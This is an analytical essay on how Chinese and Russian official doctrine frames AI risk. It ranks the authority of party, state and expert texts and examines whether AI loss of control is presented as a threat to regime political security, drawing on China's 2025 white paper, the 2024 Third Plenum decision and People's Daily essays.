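# Regime Political Security and AI Risk in Chinese and Russian Official Doctrine

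## What counts as doctrine, and what "control" of AI can mean

China and Russia both publish laws, strategies and leaders' speeches about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both treat the survival of their political order as a matter of national security. Chinese officials rank "political security", meaning the safety of Communist Party rule and the socialist system, first among the things the state protects. Russian officials give similar priority to sovereignty, constitutional order and "traditional values". When officials in either country warn of AI "risk", the word alone therefore doesn't specify who or what they think is in danger, or from whom.

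A warning about AI may concern a foreign intelligence service that spreads fake videos, a company whose chatbot discusses forbidden history, a terrorist who asks a model how to make a nerve agent, or a machine that its own operators cannot stop. AI researchers call the last of these "loss of control", meaning that an AI system acts against the will of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. Many governments now mention loss of control as a danger to humanity or to the public. To determine whether Beijing or Moscow also presents it as a danger to the ruling party or the leader, we need to decide which documents count as doctrine and what officials mean by "control".

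### Chinese documents, from the plenum to the professor

Doctrine is the body of published statements that a state requires its officials to follow. In China the Party stands above the state, so Party texts outrank government ones. In 2017 the Party added to its charter a statement that it "leads everything", a claim that covers the government, the military and the schools (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). In practice, the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the Central Committee approve the most significant policies, and the State Council (China's cabinet) implements them through its ministries (He, 2022, *Statement for the Record*).

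The report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, ranks highest. The Washington think tank CSIS calls it "arguably the most authoritative document" in the system. Between congresses, the Central Committee meets in sessions called plenums and issues decisions. Under the official rules on document types, whose Chinese text appears in CECC's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, a "decision" (决定) sets policy on important matters, and a higher body can use one to change or cancel a lower body's unsuitable decision.

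A few words from a plenum matter so much because of how leaders write such texts, according to Wang (2025) in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND. A committee drafts the Party Congress report over about a year, and party leaders and research teams recommend several thousand changes. The result is a set of fixed phrases, called *tifa*, that officials must repeat word for word, so one altered adjective can mark a new policy. In 2013, after some 200 days of drafting and, according to Party media, repeated revisions by Xi Jinping, the Central Committee upgraded its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive". Xi's own speeches belong on this level too, since the Party now checks its regulations and policy documents for agreement with them.

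Laws come next. The National People's Congress passes them within a line the Party has already set, and companies and courts must follow them. Below the laws are the regulations and articles of individual ministries. The order in which agencies sign a regulation can indicate their influence. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) notes that the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the internet regulator and ahead of five other bodies, and interprets this as a sign of its growing influence.

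Articles need more care, because a newspaper publishes many people's views. In the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's paper, an editorial carries the most weight and a "commentator" article the next most; Wang treats both as views that the Central Committee has approved. A piece under an official's name is only "semi-authoritative". Wang's example is a 2015 article on the "Chinese Dream" by Qu Qingshan, then director of the Party's history research office. Qu was about as well placed as anyone to explain the phrase, but he wrote in the *Beijing Daily*, a city paper, with no sign of institutional backing. Such a piece deserves serious attention, but as one of several opinions that senior people may hold.

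Technical standards rank lower still as evidence of what the leadership thinks, although some of them are binding. Under Article 2 of the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), developers must follow mandatory standards, while the state encourages the use of recommended ones. Standards have five levels, from national to enterprise, and according to SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*, all are voluntary except the mandatory national ones. A mandatory standard can affect an AI company far more than a minister's essay does, but it ranks lower here because the ranking is based on how much a sentence reveals about the leadership's settled view, not on legal force.

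Scholars' writings rank last as evidence of doctrine, even when the scholars work inside the Party. Blanchette's *Ideological Security as National Security* introduces a long essay by Tang Aijun of the Central Party School, who accuses the West of trying to subvert the Party through ideas such as universal values and proposes early-warning mechanisms for ideological risk. The essay is good evidence of what a well-placed researcher may recommend, but it does not show that anyone adopted the recommendation.

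### A committee's sentence and a plenum's

Two Chinese documents on AI safety offer a direct comparison. In July 2024, one clause of a long decision by the Central Committee's Third Plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. One of them was TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards. The framework covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, stress that the framework is not binding. Contributors to the framework came from government-linked technical institutes, laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

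The framework is much more detailed, but the plenum's clause carries much more authority. A plenum decision commits the whole leadership and every ministry has to act on it, whereas a framework commits only its drafters and ministries can ignore it. Lower bodies also cite higher ones for political protection, while the Central Committee has no need to cite TC260. The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from 2024, states in its opening lines that it was written to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had introduced in October 2023.

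The most authoritative texts tend to be terse, while the specific ones have little authority. One way to deal with this is to track a phrase as it moves from less authoritative texts to more authoritative ones. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) follows one such case. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology included a call to keep AI under human control at all times in a list of ethical norms. Sheehan regards that list as soft law from a single ministry, which need not reflect the leadership's views. Two years later nearly the same words appeared in Xi's initiative, which gave them the top leadership's endorsement.

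Low-ranking texts can also show where policy is heading. Within four months of its first framework, TC260 issued a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer expect the second framework to feed into binding rules similarly. A sentence about loss of control in a TC260 document is therefore worth recording as a sign of what experts have persuaded a regulator to print.

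### The Russian order

Russia has no ruling party whose committees outrank the state, and its highest-ranking documents come from the president. Under Article 80 of the constitution, the president determines the main directions of domestic and foreign policy. He approves the National Security Strategy and the national AI strategy by decree, and ministries and parliament then work out how to implement them. Presidential speeches also count as doctrine, though an improvised answer at a conference has not gone through the same drafting as a strategy.

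Federal laws come after these, then the bills that ministries draft, then the views of advisers and academics. A strategy signed by the president ranks above a statute on one branch of technology because it is better evidence of what the state thinks AI endangers. In court, federal laws prevail over decrees, since Article 90 of the constitution forbids decrees to contradict them. A ministry's bill shows only what that ministry wants until parliament passes it.

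### What public texts cannot show

Published doctrine states what leaders have agreed on after arguing in closed channels. Wang distinguishes the Party's open channel (*gongkai*) from its internal one (*neibu*), where officials may disagree with each other, and from a classified system about which public sources reveal little. An internal paper might describe an uncontrolled AI as a threat to the Party even if no public Chinese text does, so the absence of such a public text is evidence about doctrine but only weak evidence about what leaders privately fear.

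Repetition can also mislead, because party officials echo a leader's phrase to show loyalty, a practice called *biaotai*. If ten ministries repeat that AI must be "controllable", this shows that they are loyal but may reveal nothing about what any of them fears. It is more informative when an official omits the phrase or replaces it with another, because that may point to a private dispute.

Where a phrase appears in a major document, who first used it and who took it up are better guides to its importance than how often it appears. Many foreign analysts concluded that security had gained on other priorities because the word appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017. Wang rejects this method and cites a 2012 article in the Party newspaper *Study Times* that warned officials against it.

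The intended audience also matters, because a text written for foreign diplomats would be poorer evidence of what Chinese officials tell each other. Sheehan and Singer judge the second version of TC260's framework to be mainly for domestic readers, although TC260 issued both versions in English as well as Chinese. They reach this view partly because the regulator released the second version during China's own cybersecurity week and not at the United Nations meetings that began days later.

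### Four questions to put to every text

Political scientists use securitization theory to analyze claims about security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They argue that a problem becomes a security matter only when somebody with standing declares it one, however serious it is. In a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, they write that issues have to be "staged as existential threats to a referent object" (the thing that supposedly needs protection), and that the actor who stages them this way thereby wins support for emergency measures.

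Such a declaration is what philosophers call a speech act, an act performed by speaking, such as making a promise or naming a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* applies this idea to politicians' talk of threats. For example, a government that calls an epidemic a threat to the nation's existence, rather than a health problem, can close the borders instead of arguing about budgets. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes an issue recast in this way as outside normal political rules.

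The move can fail. As Léonard and Kaunert explain, an issue becomes a security issue only once an audience accepts the claim. The authors of the theory mostly leave open who that audience is, and in a one-party state the voters are a poor candidate. The Party's own officials are a better one, and *biaotai* would then be the visible sign of their acceptance, though a sign that people give under pressure. Stritzel (2007) complains more generally that the idea has not yet grown into a comprehensive theory. For the study of AI doctrine that does little harm, because one can borrow the theory's questions without its account of when a claim succeeds. Four of them are useful:

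- **Threat source.** Whom or what do officials blame: a foreign state, a domestic opponent, a company, or the AI system itself?
- **Protected object.** What do they say is in danger: humanity, the state, the Party, the leader or the public?
- **Path.** By what steps does the source harm the object?
- **Remedy.** What do they propose to do about it?

When officials write vaguely of "AI risks", the remedy they order often shows which risks they mean, because it is usually more specific. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) reports that a 2025 Chinese standard for generative AI requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" head the standard's list of risks, so the remedy is aimed at what a chatbot might say. Framework 2.0 proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations,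 which makes more sense as a response to a machine that will not obey than to forbidden speech.

Officials frame loss of control as a threat to the regime only if they name both an AI system outside human control as the threat source and the rule of the party or leader as the protected object. A warning that runaway AI could harm humanity meets only the first condition, and a warning that foreign agents could use AI to bring down the Party meets only the second.

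This strict standard excludes some tempting inferences. Sheehan and Singer, two analysts in Washington, write that Framework 2.0 reflects a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Their inference is reasonable, because if nobody controls a system, the Party does not control it either. But for it to count as doctrine, a Chinese official or institution would have to make it.

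### Safety, security and "controllable"

In English, "safety" usually refers to protection from accidents and faults, and "security" to protection from enemies. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, illustrates the difference with aviation safety, which guards against engine failure, and airport security, which guards against attackers. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both meanings. So does the Russian безопасность (*bezopasnost'*), which is used for both fire safety (пожарная безопасность) and national security (национальная безопасность).

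Specialists disagree about how the breadth of the term 安全 affects Chinese AI policy. Sheehan accepts that it can refer to anything from a catastrophic accident to the censorship of political topics, but he sees growing official interest in catastrophic risks. China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, replies that Western readers are imagining a convergence, since companies that pledge "AI safety" work under standards that put the regime's political security first. Both sides can cite texts, and the disagreement is hard to settle in general. This is a reason to ask about source and object in every case and not to draw conclusions from the word 安全 alone.

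"Control" causes more trouble, because it has three meanings that officials seldom separate.

"Control" of AI can mean that people are able to predict, correct and stop a machine's behaviour. The 2021 norms on human control use the word in this sense, which is also the one that matters for loss of control.

"Control" of AI can mean a state's control over developers and content, as distinct from control over what a model might do by itself. Singer and Sheehan mainly use the word in the first sense when they describe Chinese AI policy as swinging between control and growth. One of their examples is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports.

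Control of AI can mean that a country controls its technology supply, so that no foreign government can cut off its chips or tamper with its software. Sheehan writes that for years senior Party leaders asked that AI be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems.

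The Chinese word in that formula, 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable"), fits each of these meanings. An engineer can apply it to a model that obeys its operators, a censor to output that the state can filter, and an industrial planner to a chip that China can make at home. The word is also used outside technology. *Gao Fei on Building a China-US Relationship*, from Tracking People's Daily, translates an article on diplomacy in which the two countries' differences should stay "controllable" and the danger to prevent is a "loss of control" over the relationship. A search of Chinese newspapers for "loss of control" will therefore also return many articles about foreign policy.

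The Russian word контроль (*kontrol'*) can also mislead, because it often means checking or supervision, as in state inspection, while управление (*upravlenie*) covers steering and management. A Russian official who wants контроль over AI may be thinking of inspections rather than the ability to shut a system down.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person or state uses an AI system to do harm and the system does what that user wants. In loss of control, the system does not follow the instructions of anyone responsible for it. A government can counter misuse by restricting access, removing dangerous knowledge from the training data and prosecuting offenders. To guard against loss of control, it needs a way to stop the system and confidence that this will still work when needed.

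In official texts, "loss of control" does not always mean that humans lose control of an AI system. Framework 2.0 warns of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This warning concerns misuse by extremists and terrorists, who might extract the knowledge from an AI system. The framework addresses human control over AI systems separately, in an appendix on principles for trustworthy AI. Anyone who searched only for the phrase would therefore misclassify the weapons warning.

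### One chatbot, three explanations

In a hypothetical case, a popular chatbot in China or Russia starts telling users that the country's leader is incompetent and should resign. Officials decide that this endangers his rule. They could give at least three explanations.

| | A foreign agency tampered with it | Its training data contained such criticism | It pursues a goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
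| Threat source | The foreign agency | The developer who chose the data | The AI system, if its operators cannot correct or stop it |
| Protected object | The leader's rule | The leader's rule | The leader's rule |
| Path | Agents alter the model so that it attacks the leader | The model repeats opinions it absorbed from the internet | The model undermines the leader because that serves an aim nobody gave it |
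| Remedy | Counter-intelligence, domestic suppliers | Data filters, tests, penalties for the company | Shutdown mechanisms, limits on what the system may do unsupervised |
| Kind of problem | Misuse | A developer's failure | Loss of control |

The three cases look the same on a user's screen. Investigators might find traces of tampering, but until they do, officials choose whom to blame, and they habitually blame "hostile forces" (敌对势力), the Chinese official term for foreign and domestic opponents of Party rule. If they blame a foreign agency, they are describing a chatbot that people use as a weapon, so the text fails the test, however much alarm it expresses about the leader. In that account, the company has lost control of its product in the everyday sense, but only because other people have taken it over.

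Criticism caused by bad training data also fails the test, because the developer, though it did not want the criticism, can retrain the model or take it offline. The chatbot with a goal of its own fails too if engineers switch it off the same afternoon, since they have then only fixed a fault. It also fails if officials complain about harm to users or public order without mentioning the leader's position, because the leader's position is then not what they say they are protecting.

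We also need to check whether officials believe that a chatbot's offensive remarks can destabilize a government, since they may not. Singer and Sheehan suggest that Chinese regulators have become slightly less strict because of a doubt like this. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a stray remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen does not threaten the Party's ideological control the way a viral post can.

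## Political security in China's national security concept

Chinese officials rank dangers using the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观), which Xi Jinping introduced on 15 April 2014 at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body he chairs. Under this concept, the security of the people is the purpose of all security work, political security is its foundation, and every other field, including AI, is organized around these two.

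Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, marked the concept's tenth anniversary with an essay in the Party journal *Qiushi*, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, that traces the concept through the Party's highest texts. The 2017 Party Congress adopted it as part of the Party's basic strategy, Xi expanded it into ten requirements at a Politburo study session in December 2020, and the 2022 Congress gave national security its own chapter. A signed article ranks well below those texts, but Chen runs the ministry that pursues spies and subversives, so his essay is good evidence of how the people who enforce the concept understand it.

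### An order of priorities and a list of twenty fields

In May 2025 the government explained the concept at length in a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, which Foreign Languages Press published in Chinese and English. The white paper assigns each kind of security a role. People's security is the purpose (宗旨), political security the root (根本) and economic security the base (基础). Military, technological, cultural and social security are safeguards, and international security is a support. These terms describe different functions rather than a ranking, since a purpose is what security work is for and a root is what it depends on. The white paper gives the ranking in a separate heading, where it instructs officials to keep political security in first place (摆在首位). It also calls political security the "lifeline" of national security.

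China's national security concept covers twenty fields. In order, they are politics, military affairs, territory, the economy, finance, culture, society, science and technology, cyberspace, food, ecology, natural resources, nuclear matters, overseas interests, outer space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, AI and data. AI is nineteenth, but the newer concerns are near the end, so its position is probably a poor guide to its importance. Under the concept, the list is open-ended and changes as the country develops.

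Something can be on the list without being a threat. Food is there because China might run short of it, and the polar regions are there because China has interests in them. AI could be there because it is dangerous, because China needs it, or because rivals might deny it to China. We can only determine which from the passages that discuss AI.

The National Security Law of 2015 heads the legislation that followed Xi's speech. Chen counts more than 20 specialised security laws under it, including separate laws for cybersecurity, biosecurity and data security, and over 110 other laws and regulations that contain security clauses. Those three fields are on the same list as AI, but neither Chen nor the white paper names a separate law for AI. The white paper promises only to speed up legislation on AI, biotechnology and autonomous driving. The Party has also issued its own regulations on its leadership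 of national security work, which according to Chen settle "who leads, how to lead, who implements, how to implement".

### What political security includes

The white paper defines the core of political security as the security of state power (政权安全) and of the political system (制度安全). The most fundamental part is maintaining the Party's leadership and ruling position and the socialist system. The English version is milder. It says "it is vital to ensure the CPC's governing status" where the Chinese says "most fundamental" (最根本的), and it omits the word "leadership". A foreign reader could therefore take the English for a general remark about stable government, a reading the Chinese does not allow.

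Chen adds ideology, and he assigns enemies to each part:

- **State power (政权安全).** Officers must crack down on foreign infiltration, sabotage, subversion and separatism, and defend the Party's ruling position.
- **The political system (制度安全), or institutional security.** They must watch for hostile forces' schemes to "Westernise" and divide China, and fight anyone who slanders the socialist system.
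- **Ideology (意识形态安全).** They must hold the Party's ground in public debate against "erroneous" schools of thought and religious extremism.

"Regime security" is a closer translation of 政权安全, which is only one of the three parts of political security, but English-language writers often use it for the whole. In all three parts, the threat comes from a foreign state, a movement or a person.

Officials do not keep the categories strictly apart. The white paper's definition names state power and the political system, while a later heading adds ideology. Chen has been inconsistent too. In 2024 he treated institutional and ideological security as parts of political security. His September 2026 article on AI lists all three side by side as things that hostile forces threaten when they misuse generative AI, according to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. It would therefore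 be unwise to rest an argument on which of these labels an official uses.

Neither definition includes Xi's own position. Chen describes the "Two Establishments", the Party's formula for Xi's status as its core and for the guiding role of his ideas, as the greatest guarantee against every uncertainty. In that account, Xi protects national security and is not listed among the things at risk. An official could therefore present AI as a danger to Party rule within these definitions, but would have to go beyond them to present it as a danger to Xi personally.

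Officials must plan security in every other field from the standpoint of political security. They must also stop "nonpolitical risks" from growing into political ones, a process the Chinese text describes with a medical image, "cross-infection" (交叉感染), that is missing from the English. For example, a hospital AI failure that kills patients is at first a safety failure, but it becomes a political risk if the families blame the Party and other people join their protest. The rule gives officials a reason to watch AI accidents for political effects, without any claim that AI itself endangers the Party.

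### Whether the Party's security is also the people's

Official doctrine makes people's security the purpose of national security but puts political security first, and it holds that the two cannot conflict. Chen dates the formula to April 2018, when Xi declared people's security, political security and the supremacy of national interests to be an "organic unity". The white paper calls the Party, the people and the country "an inseparable whole" and says that nobody who tries to set the people against the Party will succeed.

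They defend this partly by definition, saying that the Party's nature and China's form of government "determine" that the three are one. They also predict that without political security, China would fall into fragmentation and disarray, national rejuvenation would become impossible, and the people's long-term interests would go unprotected.

The prediction that Party rule keeps people safe is the better argument, because it can at least be tested against history, and the white paper opens with an account of foreign aggression that the Party ended. But the prediction is not enough to support the white paper's position. If Party rule is valuable because it keeps people safe, then it is a means to safety and could fail to provide it in a particular case. Only the definition excludes that possibility, because it leaves officials no way to describe such a case.

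The obvious objection is that this makes the Party's survival the measure of both kinds of security. If a policy strengthens the Party but harms many citizens, an official who accepts the definition cannot count the harm as a loss of security, because under that definition whatever protects the Party protects the people.

There is also some evidence that the interests of the Party and the public diverge. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) notes that China spends more on police and security personnel than on its military, and that citizens have continued to express dissatisfaction despite censorship, most recently over the COVID-19 lockdowns. The white paper cites surveys in which over 90 percent of Chinese respondents trust the government, but it does not name them. Because the authorities censor criticism,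 high trust figures are weak evidence that the Party and the public always want the same things.

The drafters use the claim that Party, people and country are one to argue that the people suffer if the Party falls. They do not use it to argue that every danger to the people also endangers Party rule. They also tell officials to keep nonpolitical risks from turning political, which would make little sense if every danger to the people were already political. An official warning that AI could harm people is therefore not necessarily a warning about the regime.

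### AI reaches the Commission, 2023–2024

On 30 May 2023 the members of the National Security Commission called for work to protect political security "and improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence", according to the official news agency Xinhua, whose report Associated Press quotes.

The sentence sets two tasks and joins them with "and". The members name nobody who threatens political security and do not claim that AI does. They treat AI, like internet data, as a field that the state should govern more securely. The sentence shows that AI had reached the agenda of the Party's highest security forum, where the same people are responsible for AI and political security. This is compatible with several views of what AI might do.

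Another report of the meeting, in the *Beijing Youth Daily*, is more specific about what needs protection. According to the newspaper, the meeting reinforced the need to assess AI's potential risks, safeguard "the people's interests and national security", and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The report does not name the Party's rule, although national security includes it by definition.

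Xinhua reported that China must prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", referring to national security in general rather than AI specifically. The Associated Press also mentions a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, signed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of others. The statement came out on the same Tuesday that the Commission met, so it is unlikely to have shaped the agenda.

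A year later, three months before the Third Plenum ordered a system for overseeing AI safety, Chen wrote about AI as both a risk and a tool. In his section on risks, he lists AI with biology and data among the "non-traditional" dangers that officials must control, as opposed to traditional ones such as military or territorial threats, but he does not explain what danger AI poses. In his section on technology, he wants the security services to gather massive data, use powerful computing and advanced algorithms, and speed up "intelligent" development (智能化), the usual Chinese term for bringing AI into an organisation's work.

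In that second passage, AI is a tool of political security, and Chinese police already use it that way. The Associated Press describes near-blanket use of facial, voice and gait recognition to identify and detain people the authorities see as threatening, particularly dissidents and religious minorities. A state that relies on AI to find its opponents has another reason to want systems that obey, but Chen does not make that connection.

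### The four questions applied to the 2025 white paper

The white paper mentions AI in six places. One is the list of twenty fields, and the table applies the four questions to the other five.

| Where AI appears | Threat source | Protected object | Path | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, as they advance | Every country's national security and social stability | Risks that are hard to foresee; no steps given | None given here |
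| Self-reliance in science | Foreign control of key technologies | China's development | Other countries hold "chokepoint" technologies that China needs | A nationwide research effort, with early investment in AI |
| Emerging fields | Technology that advances faster than governance | Security, social governance, ethics | Rules arrive too late | A system to supervise and assess AI safety |
| New technologies and business models | Unmanaged effects of new technology | Social stability, fairness, workers' interests | Tension between technology and employment | Legislation, oversight, wider sharing of the gains |
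| Global cooperation | Countries that wall off technology and discriminate | An open environment for AI development | Exclusion and decoupling | Xi's AI governance initiative, help with AI skills through the United Nations |

The passage on the state of the world comes closest to treating AI itself as a source of threat, since it describes the new technologies as bringing "unpredictable risks and challenges". But the same sentence also covers quantum technology and biotechnology, so the phrase does not refer specifically to AI systems disobeying their operators. The passage does not describe loss of control, because it doesn't mention a system that people cannot correct or stop. The risk it describes is to the security of all countries, and it does not mention the Party.

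The passage on self-reliance presents AI as a field in which China should gain the lead. In a survey of China's risks, the Chinese text includes the statement that "some key core technologies are still in other people's hands" (一些关键核心技术仍受制于人), which the English version omits. The word "controllable" (可控) occurs once in the Chinese text, describing domestic supply chains. For emerging fields such as AI, the wording is "safe and reliable" (安全可靠), without "controllable", the third adjective that the *Beijing Youth Daily* had reported in 2023. One missing word is not enough to show a deliberate decision, but the document contains no reference to human control over machines.

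The passage on emerging fields is about regulation. Its heading in the Foreign Languages Press English edition translates 人工智能安全 as "AI safety and security", while the neighbouring terms for networks and data become "cybersecurity" and "data security". The translators took 安全 to cover accidents as well as enemies in the case of AI. The passage calls for a system to supervise and assess AI, and for protective measures covering personnel, technology, infrastructure and management. These measures fit either meaning, but the passage gives no detail about what assessors should test for.

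The passage on threats to the Party's rule names external anti-China forces that promote "universal values" and hostile forces that incite colour revolutions and street politics. The remedies include education in national security, a "clean" internet and the guiding position of Marxism. The document never presents AI as a danger to the Party. This passage does not mention AI, and no passage on AI mentions Party rule. The only link between the two subjects is a general instruction to plan every field from the standpoint of political security, which covers AI in the same way that it covers food.

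Zhang and Xu, two Chinese scholars, argue in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, a study from the China University of Mining and Technology, that AI both supports and endangers political security. It helps officials model decisions and track their results, but it may also make conflicts over sovereignty in cyberspace more likely, distance some users from mainstream ideology and weaken the public's identification with the political system. They attribute the danger partly to a failure of "gatekeeping" (把关), the editorial work of deciding what the public sees, and they want more human checks on recommendation algorithms. In their account, AI threatens the Party's standing by affecting what people read and believe. An operator can still change an algorithm that recommends the wrong articles, so this risk does not involve loss of control. The study also presents the views of two scholars, not official doctrine.

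### AI as a "key variable" in 2026

Party writing in 2026 gives AI a larger role. People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), an essay of 16 June, opens by claiming that AI is deeply restructuring the boundaries and system of national security and has become a "key variable" (关键变量) in it. Two years earlier, Chen had listed AI among a few non-traditional risks. Because a variable can help or harm, the phrase gives AI more importance without calling it a source of threat.

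The essay's title, roughly "escorting the high-quality development of AI with high-level security", shows how the concept now applies to AI. The 2025 white paper uses the same pair of phrases for the country as a whole, saying that security makes development possible and development provides the resources for security. In the essay, AI replaces the economy as what security is supposed to protect. On this reading, a safety rule that stopped AI from developing would defeat its own purpose.

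The writer then quotes Xi on the need to study and prevent AI's potential risks and to safeguard the people's interests and national security. The *Beijing Youth Daily* used almost the same words in its report on the Commission's meeting three years earlier. This is evidently a stock phrase, and its repetition is better evidence of message discipline than of growing alarm. The essay is also of modest rank, since it appeared in a column of longer essays rather than as an editorial or a "commentator" article.

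A later essay in the same column, People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), starts from the premise that AI's safety and controllability are increasingly a precondition for its high-quality development. It quotes Xi's instruction, in his speech at the World AI Conference that July, to "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability" (强化风险意识，确保安全可控). The term "controllable" reappears here, now attributed to Xi, although the phrase does not specify who must control what.

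Xi gave that speech to an international audience in Shanghai and spoke about humanity. In the text that People's Daily (2026) printed on 18 July, he asks how people should live with machines once machines begin to think, and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He wants AI to help maintain "common security", the Chinese term for security that all countries share. The essayist in China used an instruction from this speech to introduce an argument about China's own development.

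## The 2024 Third Plenum and the AI safety supervision system

In July 2024, two years before Xi told the Shanghai conference to keep AI controllable, the Central Committee's Third Plenum ordered officials to supervise AI safety. The order is twelve Chinese characters in a long decision that is mostly about the economy. A separate sentence in the decision covers generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request. The drafters put the two sentences in different chapters, and that placement is the best evidence of what they wanted each one to protect.

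### What a third plenum decides

A Central Committee serves for five years and usually holds seven plenums, the third of which tends to deal with the economy. The most famous third plenum, in 1978, began China's "Reform and Opening Up" (Bit Wise, *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*). The 2024 plenum adopted the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). "Resolution" is the official English translation of 决定, which other translators translate as "decision". The document has roughly 20,000 characters, 60 numbered tasks and 336 reform measures (China Brief, *Wolf Worriers*, 2024).

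A plenum decision binds every ministry, and officials have further reasons to take the wording of this one seriously. Xi chaired the drafting group, with three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee as his deputies, according to *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a client briefing by the consultancy Hutong Research. About 70 people worked on the text, and 55 central departments and units supplied 78 research reports. The decision also sets 2029 as the deadline for all its measures, so superiors have a date on which to ask for results.

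The order may still not be carried out. A third plenum in 2013 announced ambitious reforms, but China Brief quotes an assessment by the research firm Rhodium Group that in most of the areas the plenum advertised, they "stalled or were eventually reversed". The 2024 wording is therefore firm evidence of what the leadership committed itself to, but much weaker evidence that officials would go on to build it.

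### Two sentences in two chapters

AI comes up four times in the decision, by Bit Wise's count. Two mentions are in lists, one of strategic industries and one of fields for cooperation with other countries. The other two are separate instructions.

The official English version of the safety sentence includes an instruction for officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese (建立人工智能安全监管制度) is closer to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The sentence is in chapter 13, on national security, which has no counterpart in the 2013 decision. It comes at the end of task 51, on public safety, and covers both cybersecurity and AI. The rest of the task covers emergency command, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicines, and biosecurity.

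The Third Plenum decision calls for officials to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing" generative AI (完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制). This sentence appears in chapter 10, on culture, under task 40, on governing the internet. The text just before it calls for managing news propaganda and online opinion together. The text after it covers law in cyberspace, a lasting mechanism for governing the "online ecosystem", and the protection of minors.

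Most of the other items in task 51 protect the public from things that can kill or injure many people without anyone intending it: floods, factory explosions, tainted food and epidemics. Cybersecurity, which shares a sentence with AI, is the exception because it usually means defending against an attacker. AI's placement in this list suggests that the drafters were thinking more of physical or technical harm than of speech. It doesn't show whether they expected accidents or attacks, and nothing in the task describes a system that escapes its operators.

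Task 40 is meant to protect public opinion and, through it, the official ideology, which Chen Yixin counts as part of political security. So although the generative AI sentence is outside the national security chapter, it bears more directly on the Party's hold on power than the AI safety sentence does. But the measures around it target people who publish and spread content, and the drafters do not suggest that a model might act against those who run it.

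The plenum told officials to "improve" (完善) the management of generative AI, for which they had issued rules in 2023, but to "establish" (建立) the AI safety supervision system, which did not yet exist. The word for "system", 制度, usually means a set of rules and procedures, so ministries could comply without creating a new regulator.

The drafters may simply have placed each sentence beside work that officials at the CAC, the internet regulator, were already doing, since the agency handles both cybersecurity and online content. Even so, they treated AI safety and the management of generative AI as two jobs, though they could easily have covered both in one sentence.

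### The Party's own explanation

After a plenum, Party publishers explain its decision to members. Two of them produced Study Press' *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, one under the Central Committee's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages Party personnel. The guide has less authority than the decision, but its writers answer to these departments, and question 97 directly addresses why China needs a supervision system for AI.

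The first of their three reasons is the speed of the technology. Large models have made breakthroughs, and AI may change the structure of employment, clash with law and social ethics, invade privacy and unsettle the norms of international relations. The writers expect effects on government management, economic security, social stability and global governance, and want regulators to act in advance.

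Their second reason is economic. They argue that China should learn from countries that developed first and governed later, and should reject growth "at the expense of safety". Officials, they say, should examine each "disruptive innovation" for loopholes and blind spots and promptly deal with any they find. This position is stronger than the Party's usual remark that development and security support each other, because they acknowledge that the two can conflict and say that safety should not give way.

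The third reason is China's standing abroad. The writers note that the United States has set AI standards, that the European Union has written regulations and that Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. They present Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as China's contribution and object to "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), the Biden administration's phrase for its limits on technology exports.

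The answer mentions neither catastrophic risk nor political security. It comes closest to catastrophic risk when it says that AI affects the fate of all humanity and may carry risks that are hard to foresee, but it describes no disaster or loss of control. Its nearest reference to political security is "social stability", which officials often use as a euphemism for the absence of protest. It also repeats a stock phrase that Xi has used since 2018, that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but doesn't specify who should control it.

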